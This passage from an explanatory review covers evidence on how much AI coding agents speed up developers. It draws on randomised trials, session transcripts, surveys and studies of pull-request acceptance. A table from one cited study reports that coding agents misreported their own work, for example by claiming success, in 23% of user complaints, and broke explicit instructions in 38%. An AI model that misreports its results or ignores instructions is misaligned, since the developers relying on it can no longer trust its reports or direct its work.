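If the developer submits all ten tasks, the researchers can find that AI cuts the total hours by about 66%. But developers don't want to risk being assigned to spend 20 hours without AI on a task that could take two with it. If the developer keeps the two large tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find a saving of 5%. Their randomisation is flawless and their result is correct for the other eight tasks, but adding more tasks of the same kind would only make them more confident in the 5%.

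The estimated saving also depends on how tasks are averaged. METR's model uses logarithms, so a task that shrinks from 20 hours to 2 counts the same as one that shrinks from 20 minutes to 2. Such a model would give a typical saving of about 39% per task across all ten tasks, compared with a 66% saving in total hours, which would matter more to an employer who pays by the hour.

The example uses extreme numbers based on what one developer told METR, and nobody measured the 2 or 20 hours. It also assumes that the developer knows in advance which tasks AI will speed up. If developers can't tell, the tasks they withhold will be no different on average from those they submit, and withholding them will barely affect the estimate. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that developers can tell, since those in the trial expected AI to help and it didn't.

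### Can developers tell which tasks will gain?

METR published the data from the second trial, including the forecasts developers made before each task was randomised. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses these forecasts to check whether AI saved more time on tasks where developers expected it to. It estimates that AI reduced the time taken by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest.

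So developers may have some ability to pick out the right tasks, which METR's worry depends on, but the evidence is weak. TFD gives no confidence intervals, and chose the one-hour cutoff after trying other methods, deliberately favouring a large difference. METR's interval for the new developers alone is 24 percentage points wide, and splitting the data makes the estimates less precise, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

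The cutoff also sorts tasks by length. AI can only save an hour on a task that takes more than an hour by hand, so developers expected every task in the 12% group to take at least that long. AI might help more with long tasks in general, in which case a developer could get the same result by choosing tasks by their expected length.

TFD also found that savings differed between developers, with an estimated 25% for the developer who gained the most. As a rough exercise, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains. This gave an overall saving of 20%, which TFD does not present as a best guess. The true figure could be much higher if the missing tasks are like the two large ones in the invented example, because no task left in the sample resembles them.

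### Other designs

METR lists six ways to continue. It spells out some of the trade-offs, and the rest follow from how each design works.

| Design | What it fixes | What it makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intense trials, possibly with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or hold tasks back | It costs more, and a few intense days may not resemble ordinary work |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Nobody can hold tasks back | The researchers choose the task, and participants lose the advantage of knowing their own code |
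| Each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing | Developers have no reason to hold back particular tasks | More developers refuse, and the results are less precise |
| Records of everyday work | Nobody has to give up AI | People who use AI more may differ in other ways |
| Questionnaires | They can reach people who would refuse a trial | They depend on felt speed |
| Tests of agents working alone | No human has to take part | They don't measure a person's time |

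The third design is less precise because developers differ from one another. Suppose one developer usually finishes in half the estimated time and another takes twice the estimated time. In METR's original design, both work with and without AI, so this difference largely cancels out. If one always uses AI and the other never does, the difference between them gets mixed up with the effect of AI, and collecting more tasks from the same two people wouldn't separate the two.

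METR's original design may still work inside a company. *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) adapts it for ordinary software teams and suggests comparing a lot of expensive AI with a little cheap AI. That should reduce refusals, because nobody has to work without AI, but it can't measure AI's total contribution. Shore also warns against comparing a team before and after it adopts AI. Companies often simplify their procedures at the same time, for instance by putting developers in closer contact with people who know the business, and this speeds up work with or without AI.

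Both METR trials timed the developer who made each change, including any repairs after review, but not the colleague who reviewed it. Records of everyday work can cover the reviewer's time too. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared early and late adopters of AI coding tools over the same period, across 718 companies. Coding became more productive, but output didn't rise as much. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A trial that times only the developer who made the change could therefore find a speed-up much larger than the whole team's gain. However, the companies chose when to adopt AI rather than being randomly assigned a date, so other differences between early and late adopters may have affected the results.

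### The November 2026 pilot

METR has since tried the fixed-task design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), where "uplift" means the change in a person's speed or output due to AI. Every participant had the same task, which was to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing AI model) run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active human time.

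People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This design avoids the main problems of the second trial. Nobody had to work without AI, so participants had less reason to refuse, and they couldn't withhold tasks. METR also counted only active human time, which clearly excluded the hours when an agent worked alone. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how fast the participants would have been without either. The 1.8 figure refers to how much faster people reached the same point, not how much faster their scripts ran.

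The study is also a pilot with a single task, which suits AI well. An agent can run the script, read off the time, change something and try again. METR lists optimisation among the kinds of work where progress is easy to check and agents do best. An agent has no such number to improve when it redesigns a database or tries to fix a bug that nobody can reproduce.

The pilot doesn't update the 19% either. The Spanish version of METR's list of research notes (*Notas de investigación*) includes no other randomised trial of developers up to the end of November 2026. Most of METR's other recent work on the question uses surveys, transcripts of coding sessions and economic models.

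A better model may also make less difference in ordinary work than in the pilot. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examined Claude Code use during a 19-day period when Fable 5 was unavailable, and after five model upgrades. The newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on coding benchmarks, but the work that developers kept showed no corresponding improvement. The share of pull requests that failed automated checks also hardly changed (+0.3 points, interval −1.4 to +2.0).

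The two results don't necessarily conflict. METR's participants spent all their time on one measurable goal, whereas developers at work also have to decide what to build and wait for colleagues to review their work. Developers may also use a better model to attempt harder tasks or to finish work early, and neither would show up in counts of completed work.

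## Logs and surveys of everyday use

Records of ordinary use avoid the main problem of METR's second trial, because nobody has to work without AI. Coding agents save a transcript of each session, which shows what the person typed, what the agent did and which files changed. A company that sells an agent can study hundreds of thousands of these transcripts.

A transcript covers only work done with AI, so someone has to estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. Developers' own estimates of this were badly wrong in METR's first trial.

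### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. It includes only sessions in which a person and the agent took turns, so it excludes automated runs, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use.

A Claude model read each transcript and classified the session as one of nine kinds of work, based on its main goal. Some of the nine are combined here.

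| Kind of work | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Fixing something broken | 26% |
| Building something new | 25% |
| Operating software (such as deploying, configuring or monitoring it) | 17% |
| Understanding existing code or planning a change | 14% |
| Analysing data or writing documents | 13% |
| Testing code or directing other agents | 5% |

Anthropic checked these labels against automatic records of each session. Some code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code. This supports that broad label, but doesn't show that the model correctly distinguishes repairs from new features.

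Over the seven months, repairs fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and data analysis and writing together doubled to about 20%. Anthropic also estimated what each job would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose by 27%. It calls these estimates coarse and uses them mainly for comparisons over time.

The table doesn't show which tasks agents do well, since a large share for repairs could mean that agents fix bugs well or that they create many bugs to fix. Better models and new kinds of users could both have caused the fall in repairs. The study's main text reports success rates by the user's expertise and occupation, but not by kind of work.

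### Understanding the problem or knowing how to code

Anthropic couldn't ask users whether they got what they wanted, so it measured success in two ways, both based on the transcripts. For "judged success", a model decides whether the person succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. "Verified success" also requires at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation.

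The model also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, which is different from being able to program. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce counts as an expert at that task.

| | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions by novices | 15% | 77% |
| Sessions by intermediate users and above | 28–33% | 91–92% |

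These figures compare sessions that match on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad occupation group. Most of the gain is between the novice and intermediate levels. The low rates of verified success don't mean that most sessions failed, since a user can get a good answer to a question about the code without producing a commit or test.

Occupation made less difference. In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The figures for at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Anthropic concludes that understanding the problem matters more than a background in coding.

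That may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the sample size suggests. The expertise and success ratings come from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise is whether the user corrects the agent or the agent corrects the user. A user may therefore look more expert because the session went smoothly. Anthropic also inferred people's occupations, not their training, and an accountant may have learned to program at university. A lawyer's script that flags missing clauses in contracts may also be easier to write than a change to a large program.

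Anthropic sells Claude Code, wrote the study, holds the data and used its own model to do the grading. Outsiders can't reread the transcripts to check the grades. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the finding that people outside software do nearly as well, because it would like them as customers. OpenAI is in the same position with *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which analyses OpenAI's records of Codex use.

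### METR's estimate of time saved

Amy Deng of METR tried to get an estimate of uplift from transcripts, as a cheaper alternative to trials. Seven of METR's technical staff supplied 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026. The method has four steps:

1. A language model shortens each transcript by summarising what the agent did, but keeps the code changes in full.
2. A second model, the LLM judge, works out which parts of the job succeeded. It estimates how long an experienced engineer who knows the project would need to produce the same results without AI. Failed and abandoned work counts as zero, and so does time spent setting up the agent.
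3. To measure the time that the person actually spent, the method counts the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. A window counts once even if they were using several agents.
4. For each person and day, it divides the estimated time without AI by the time spent.

If someone typed messages in 18 windows (three hours) and the judge estimated that the day's results would take 12 hours unaided, the saving is a factor of four.

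The estimates for the seven people ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 with statistical uncertainty included. The person with the highest estimate used Claude Code for 11 hours on a typical active day and had more than two main agents running on average, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. In their most extreme session, two typed messages led to an evaluation of 23 software tools, which the judge estimated would have taken 13 hours by hand.

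Deng compared the judge's estimates with 34 made by METR staff. The judge was typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too high. The measure of time spent is also rough. It counts one short message as ten minutes and omits half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing.

Deng calls the result a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive the staff became. There are several reasons to expect the true figure to be lower:

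- People use Claude Code where they expect it to help. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day, and spends the other half in meetings, gets through only 2.5 times as much.
- Staff specialise, so they would have needed less time than the generic engineer whom the judge imagines.
- The judge tends to assume success when a user leaves without complaining, and it can't see when a later session undoes the work.
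- Some of the tasks would never have been done by hand.

When Deng asked several of the staff how much faster they had been on particular days, every answer was below the method's estimate for that person. The bound is "soft" because the transcripts leave out other uses of AI, such as chatbots, which might have saved even more time, though Deng doubts that they did for these seven people.

### The same idea applied to Codex

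Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, adapted Deng's method to study the engineers who build Codex. OpenAI develops Codex in a public repository, so Epoch didn't need private data. It had three AI models estimate how long each pull request merged between April 2025 and June 2026 would take an experienced engineer without AI. It then added up the estimated hours per day for each of 41 core contributors.

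| Quarter | Days with at least 12 hours of estimated work | Days with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The last column may overstate AI's help, because Epoch inferred the working days from the dates of commits. If an engineer worked on something for three days and committed it all on the third, all the work would be counted on that day, which could push the total past the 24 hours that a person could work unaided. The level also depends on the judge, since for a typical pull request the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The rise since late 2025 is more convincing than any single figure, because a judge that always overestimates would do so in every quarter.

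Unlike METR, Epoch doesn't know how long the engineers worked, so it can't calculate a saving per hour. Its judges saw only the finished changes, and METR's check against human estimates doesn't apply to them. But Epoch counted only code that the project accepted, whereas METR's judge had to guess from the conversation whether the work had succeeded. Epoch also calls its result an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

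### Asking 349 people

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI changed their speed and, separately, the value of their work. The group included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One version asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them.

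The gap between the two figures suggests respondents saw some difference between doing more and achieving more. Either figure may be inaccurate, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. Two of the value questions also should have produced matching answers but didn't.

METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described agents doing things that METR found hard to believe. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. The remaining two had given too little detail to judge.

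METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff know about its first trial and have corrected for overconfidence, which would make their answers the most accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

### Why time saved exceeds value gained

In a hypothetical 40-hour week, a researcher spends four hours using AI to build a small website that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours.

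Without AI, the same week's output would have taken 156 hours, 36 for her usual work and 120 for the website, so she could truthfully say that AI made her 3.9 times as fast. A log of her agent sessions would cover only the four hours she spent on the website and show a 30-fold speedup. But before AI, she never thought the website was worth 120 hours of her time. If it is worth as much to her as six hours of her usual work, AI raised the value of her week's output by 5%, from 40 hours of usual work to 42.

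This is task substitution: when AI makes some tasks cheap, people do more of them, including tasks they would never have done by hand. METR (2026) sets out the consequences in *Task Substitution and Uplift*. "Old tasks" are what someone would do in a day without AI, and "new tasks" are what they choose to do once they have it. The two time-based measures are:

- uplift on old tasks = time for the old tasks without AI / time for the old tasks with AI
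- uplift on new tasks = time for the new tasks without AI / time for the new tasks with AI

Under certain assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two measures. The first is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that now takes less time. The second is too high because it counts all the new tasks as work people would have done without AI.

In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests. With AI, the old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks would have taken 12 hours by hand, an uplift of 50%. METR supposes that the value of the day's work equals √(documents × pull requests), so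 the value of each kind of work depends partly on the amount of the other. That value rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 41%.

METR also works through a case in which a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one.

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

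The more AI speeds up some tasks compared with others, the less the time saved reveals about the value gained.

METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them started making personal apps once Claude Code could produce a working one in a single attempt. An app that would have taken him months now took minutes. He had made almost no apps before, so they were probably worth little to him compared with the effort of making them. The uplift on such tasks can exceed the gain in value by any factor.

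Tasks that wouldn't have been done without AI seem to be common. In the sample that METR used to check its LLM judge, one staff member said that 3.5 of eight pull requests wouldn't have existed without AI, and those pull requests made up about 47% of that person's estimated hours.

The mathematics assumes that people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI speeds up each task. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised the assumptions about how people value their work. Cunningham and Whitfill agreed that they had simplified, but replied that the main result holds under broader assumptions. Mistaken beliefs about speed are a harder problem, because a developer who wrongly thinks that AI is fast at some task may switch to it and end up with less value than before. METR acknowledges that such errors could reverse the order of the measures.

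Kwa (2026), also at METR, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half a researcher's time, AI didn't help with the other half, and the two combine as in METR's formula, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that each new line is as useful as an old one. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa settles on a factor of about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree.

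### What logs show about kinds of task

METR's trials timed whole issues, whereas logs show what people ask for along the way. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had agreed to share the sessions, so other researchers can check the work. Requests for help with understanding code made up 18% of the total, compared with 12% for new code and 12% for debugging.

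Logs also show that users objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of their requests, and after 74% of those about user interfaces. Agents may be worse at interfaces, or people may find it easier to see what they dislike on a screen. We also don't know how often the same users would correct a human colleague.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) grouped about 16,000 such complaints from 20,574 sessions, including an earlier batch from SWE-chat. A complaint could belong to more than one group.

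| What the agent did | Share of complaints |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| Misread what the user wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work, for example by claiming success | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |

A trial that records only hours would show that such sessions took longer, but not that users complained more often about ignored instructions than about bad code. Tang and colleagues could count only the failures that users complained about in the chat, so they missed any developer who deleted the agent's work without comment and wrote her own.

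SWE-chat has a larger gap, because a session becomes public only if the developer commits something. An LLM judge gave the recorded sessions an average of 73 out of 100 for success. If unrecorded sessions in which the user abandoned everything made up 20% of the total, and each scored zero, the average would be 59. Success is also hard to judge from a transcript. When two people rated the same 90 sessions, their agreement was only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect.

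The code developers keep is firmer evidence than a judge's opinion of the conversation. About 59% of the code that agents wrote in SWE-chat ended up in commits. The share was 65% when the agent wrote practically all of the committed code and 56% when the person wrote some of it too. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher share could mean either better code or less careful checking. An automatic security scan gives some reason to suspect less checking, since it flagged about three times as many new problems per line in commits written almost entirely by agents.

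## Pull requests on GitHub, sorted by type of task

A maintainer eventually merges or closes a pull request, and that decision is firmer evidence of the work's quality than the guess of a person or LLM judge who reads the coding session afterwards. Open-source projects make these decisions in public, so researchers can count how often maintainers accept agents' bug fixes, new features or documentation.

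Most of this research uses the AIDev dataset. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced it with about 457,000 pull requests. The larger version in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and ends on 1 August 2025. It covers five agents: Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Cognition's Devin.

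### How AIDev finds and labels pull requests

To find pull requests that agents wrote, Li and colleagues search GitHub for traces that each agent usually leaves:

- Codex, Copilot and Cursor: a branch name that starts with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/"
- Devin: its own bot account as the author
- Claude Code: the words "Co-Authored-By: Claude" in the pull request

Developers can remove some of these traces. If someone deletes the line about Claude, the pull request drops out of the agent group and may end up in a comparison group of human-written pull requests.

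The language model GPT-4.1-mini then uses each pull request's title and description, but not its code, to assign it one type from Conventional Commits, a common scheme for labelling changes. The types include features, bug fixes, documentation, tests, performance, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and chores (routine maintenance). A pull request that adds a feature and fixes two bugs gets only the label that its description suggests.

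Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars (roughly GitHub's version of bookmarks). Features make up 43% of the subset, bug fixes 24%, documentation 12% and performance 1%. Codex wrote 65% of these pull requests, so overall averages mostly reflect Codex's results.

### Acceptance by type of task

Two studies of this subset report acceptance rates by type of task. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, kept only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in repositories with permissive licences. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, kept nearly all the pull requests and counted those still open as not accepted. They give a separate rate for each agent, and we can average these rates, weighted by each agent's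 number of pull requests.

| | Pinna and colleagues | Combined from Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 7,156, closed and reviewed | 33,549, including open ones |
| Period | December 2024 to July 2025 | Up to 1 August 2025 |
| Chores | 84.0% | 69% |
| Documentation | 82.1% | 84% |
| Code style | 78.1% | 78% |
| Automated checks (CI) | 75.0% | 79% |
| Build settings | 72.5% | 75% |
| Refactoring | 71.2% | 70% |
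| New features | 66.1% | 71% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% | 65% |
| Tests | 61.5% | 79% |
| Performance | 55.4% | 55% |

Documentation is near the top of both columns, bug fixes are near the bottom, and performance is last. Pinna and colleagues' figure for performance has a margin of error of about 13 points, because the standard deviation they report implies a sample of only about 56 pull requests. But Rahman and colleagues found almost the same rate among 340 performance pull requests.

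Chores, however, come first in one column and eighth in the other, while tests go from ninth to about third. The difference for tests is probably due to Codex, which wrote 86% of the test pull requests in the larger sample and had 84% of them accepted. Rahman and colleagues report that 98.2% of Codex's pull requests have no written comments. A study that includes only pull requests with an outside response therefore leaves out most of Codex's work. Codex's share of pull requests is 65% in the larger sample and 28% in the smaller one.

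### Narrower categories, and infrastructure above 90%

"Feature" is a broad category, which could mean a new button or a new database. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) tried to find narrower categories in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* They analysed 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python repositories, up to 20 November 2025, but their evidence on task types comes only from the 9,428 that agents wrote.

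Mazloomzadeh and colleagues derived their task categories from the pull requests themselves. They had a language model summarise each pull request, grouped similar summaries by computer, then named the groups and merged those that overlapped, which left 24 categories. When they checked 100 pull requests by hand, 87 were in a suitable category.

They then divided each repository's period of agent use into four equal stages. The acceptance rate was often above 90% for infrastructure and configuration, such as automated workflows, build settings and dependencies (the outside packages a project relies on). It was mostly 60–80% for implementing new functions. Three categories fell to about 60% or lower in at least one stage: connecting software to language models, evaluating models, and templates in JSON, a common data format.

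Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that agents do best when a change is local and easy to check. That fits the ranking, but they didn't measure how local the changes were. The advantage also shrank over time. In the last stage, many categories had rates between 60% and 75%, and the rates for tests and dependencies had fallen noticeably.

The category rates don't adjust for which agent did the work or where. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) shows that this matters a lot for infrastructure as code, which means files that describe servers and cloud services so that software can set them up automatically.

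| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Difference from humans in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 199,343 | 78.9% | – |
| Agent, not disclosed | 27,842 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Agent, disclosed | 10,779 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |

The undisclosed agents' pull requests have an acceptance rate 8.5 points higher than humans' overall, but a lower rate than humans' within the same repository, after adjusting for the size of the change, the tool and the month. This can happen if the agents do much of their work in repositories that merge almost everything. So a 90% acceptance rate for infrastructure may partly reflect repositories that accept most pull requests, and it doesn't show that agents are better at infrastructure than the people who work in those repositories.

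### Why the rankings of agents disagree

Analyses of the same dataset have produced very different scores for the same agents. The table adds a count of only closed pull requests from *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026).

| | Li and colleagues (2025) | Rahman and colleagues | Nakashima and colleagues | Pinna and colleagues | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
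| Data end | June 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 | July 2025 | November 2025 |
| Open requests | Not accepted | Not accepted | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Codex | 65.3% | 83% | 85.8% | 77.9% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 66% | 71.3% | 71.9% | 84.3% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 67% | 74.6% | 74.5% | 63.9% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 55% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 43.0% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 45% | 55.0% | 68.0% | 59.6% |

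Copilot's acceptance rate is 45% in one study and 68% in another, although both use the same subset of AIDev. We can trace the difference step by step:

1. If we count all of Copilot's pull requests, including open ones, maintainers had merged about 43%.
2. Rahman and colleagues instead take the average of the ten task types, which gives 45%. In that average, 15 style changes count as much as 1,993 bug fixes.
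3. If we go back to counting pull requests but leave out the open ones, as Nakashima and colleagues do, the rate is 55.0%.
4. With Pinna and colleagues' requirements for a permissive licence and an outside response, it is 68.0%.

Most of the gap comes from the treatment of open pull requests and the filters. The averaging method makes little difference, and Copilot's code is the same throughout.

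The last step raises Copilot's merge rate but lowers Codex's, from 85.8% to 77.9%. About 62% of the closed Copilot pull requests it removes had been rejected, while about 87% of the Codex ones had been merged. It seems that when nobody commented, Copilot's pull requests were usually rejected and Codex's were usually merged.

Acceptance rates also depend on when the data were collected. The data in Li and colleagues' first version end in June 2025, about a month after pull requests from Codex and Copilot began to appear in large numbers. Almost 30% of Copilot's pull requests were still open at that point and were counted as not accepted.

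In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' study, either Codex or Claude Code ranks first, depending on whether merge rates are adjusted for differences between repositories. In the raw counts, 90% of Codex's 6,057 pull requests were merged, compared with 76% of Claude Code's 219. Their statistical model, which estimates how each agent would do in a typical repository, puts Claude Code ahead by 84.3% to 73.5%. But that difference isn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish which agent is better.

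### How much the mix of tasks matters

Pinna and colleagues warn that an agent can look better simply because people give it easier work. Suppose two agents are equally good, and maintainers accept 82.1% of each agent's documentation and 66.1% of its features. One agent's work is 80% documentation, and the other's is 20%. Their overall rates are:

- mostly documentation: 0.8 × 82.1% + 0.2 × 66.1% = 78.9%
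- mostly features: 0.2 × 82.1% + 0.8 × 66.1% = 69.3%

A buyer who saw only the totals would think the first agent was almost ten points better.

Differences in the mix of tasks are a good reason to compare agents within each type of task, but they don't explain the rankings. In Rahman and colleagues' data, Codex is about 40 percentage points ahead of Copilot overall, and it is ahead on every type of task. If Copilot had Codex's mix of tasks but kept its own acceptance rate for each type, its overall rate would still be about 43%.

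How each product submits its work to GitHub may matter more. Copilot opens a draft pull request when it starts, so its failures are public. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026), pull requests by Codex and Claude Code, and most of those by Cursor, come from the developer's own account. That developer may have discarded several bad attempts before submitting a good one. The acceptance rate would then be closer to pass@k (at least one success in *k* attempts) than to pass@1, and *k* would be unknown.

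Even within task types, few differences between agents are clear. Pinna and colleagues made 64 comparisons between pairs of agents, and only six were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Five of the six were for bug fixes, where Codex had 83.0% of its pull requests accepted and Devin had 45.6%. Claude Code's 92.3% acceptance rate for documentation is based on only 13 pull requests, 12 of which were accepted.

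### Agents compared with human authors

Li and colleagues' first study also sampled 6,628 pull requests by humans from the same popular repositories. Maintainers had merged 76.8% of them, a higher share than for any of the agents. The exception was documentation, where they had merged 88.6% of pull requests by Codex, 85.7% by Claude Code and 76.5% by humans, though Claude Code had only about 14 such pull requests. Nakashima and colleagues, who used more recent data and left out open pull requests, found a merge rate of 82.6% for humans, slightly below Codex and above the other four agents.

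But many human authors can merge their own code, which gives them an advantage unrelated to its quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined this for fixes to performance problems, using repositories where the same maintainers reviewed pull requests from both agents and humans.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by a third party | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |

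From these figures, the overall merge rates are about 41% for agents and 80% for humans. If unapproved human pull requests had been merged as rarely as unapproved agent ones, the human rate would have been about 57%. More than half of the gap therefore comes from the difference in how often unapproved pull requests were merged. Of the unapproved human pull requests that were merged, 88% were merged by their own author.

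At Airbyte, a company that makes software for moving data, the two measures rank agents and humans in opposite order. Third parties approved 72 of 169 agent pull requests and only 17 of 162 human ones, but 71 of the agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 152 of the humans'.

Still, agents' pull requests were approved less often across the repositories as a whole, and that part of the gap could well be due to quality. Farrag also cites a study that compared pull requests people made with Claude Code to ones the same people wrote themselves in the same projects. Maintainers merged the Claude Code ones less often. This comparison is fairer because each person has the same standing with the maintainers in both cases.

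### Why maintainers reject agents' work

Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from humans. Nobody had explained the rejection in 67.9% of all cases, and in 62.4% of those from humans.

Among the rest, the most common reason was that someone had solved the problem another way. Inactivity was also common, mainly because Devin can automatically close a pull request after a week without activity. Inactivity accounted for 32% of Devin's rejections in the sample. Some people only wanted to see what an agent would do and never meant to merge the result.

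Seven reasons for rejection appeared only among agents' pull requests, including changes too large to review and distrust of AI-generated code. However, the sample contained five times as many rejected pull requests from agents as from humans, and most of the seven reasons were rare. For example, 1.5% of the agents' rejections were for changes that were too large. If the true share were the same for humans, a sample of 109 human rejections would still contain no examples about one time in five.

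Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, looked for evidence beyond the comments, such as failed tests. They excluded pull requests without human comments and inspected 353 rejections:

- 35.7% were clear failures by the agent, such as code that didn't work.
- 31.2% had to do with workflow, such as duplicates, inactivity or a change submitted to the wrong place.
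- 33.1% had no visible reason.

The reasons for rejection differ a lot between agents. Clear failures made up 48% of Codex's rejections but only 24% of Devin's, while workflow reasons accounted for 45% of Devin's. In Peralta and colleagues' full dataset, maintainers merged 71% of Codex's closed pull requests and 54% of Devin's. If we exclude workflow rejections, assuming they are as common in the full dataset as in the sample, the merge rates rise to roughly 75% and 68%, and Codex's lead shrinks from 17 points to 7.

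*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers rejected 46% of bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It sorted 306 unmerged fixes into four broad groups: the fix was wrong or incomplete, it failed the automated checks, the agent failed to produce it, or the bug wasn't a priority. Only the first three reflect the agent's ability.

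*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined a further 600 pull requests. Farrag summarises the paper as finding that most rejected pull requests were abandoned by reviewers, were duplicates, or failed builds or tests, and that maintainers merged larger changes less often.

Studying why pull requests were rejected is slow. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, spent about 100 person-hours on 326 rejected fixes, or about 18 minutes each. This helps explain why studies of rejection reasons use samples of a few hundred pull requests, while acceptance rates are based on tens of thousands.

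### Large repositories

A common explanation for agents' failures is that they lose track of the code in large projects. Farrag's study, from October 2026, tests a related idea by looking at what reviewers write. If agents know only the parts of a project that they happen to read, reviewers should have to point out existing code more often as projects grow. In one of the study's examples, an agent changed a file and the reviewer told it to use a helper function that already existed in a file the agent hadn't touched.

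Farrag wrote a program to detect such comments and ran it on 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories. About 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The odds of a comment doing so were 1.35 times as high in a repository with ten times as many code files. For example, if 5% of comments in one repository named outside code, we would expect about 6.6% in a repository ten times the size. Most of the increase was between small and mid-sized repositories, and the estimates for the largest ones were too imprecise to tell whether the increase continued.

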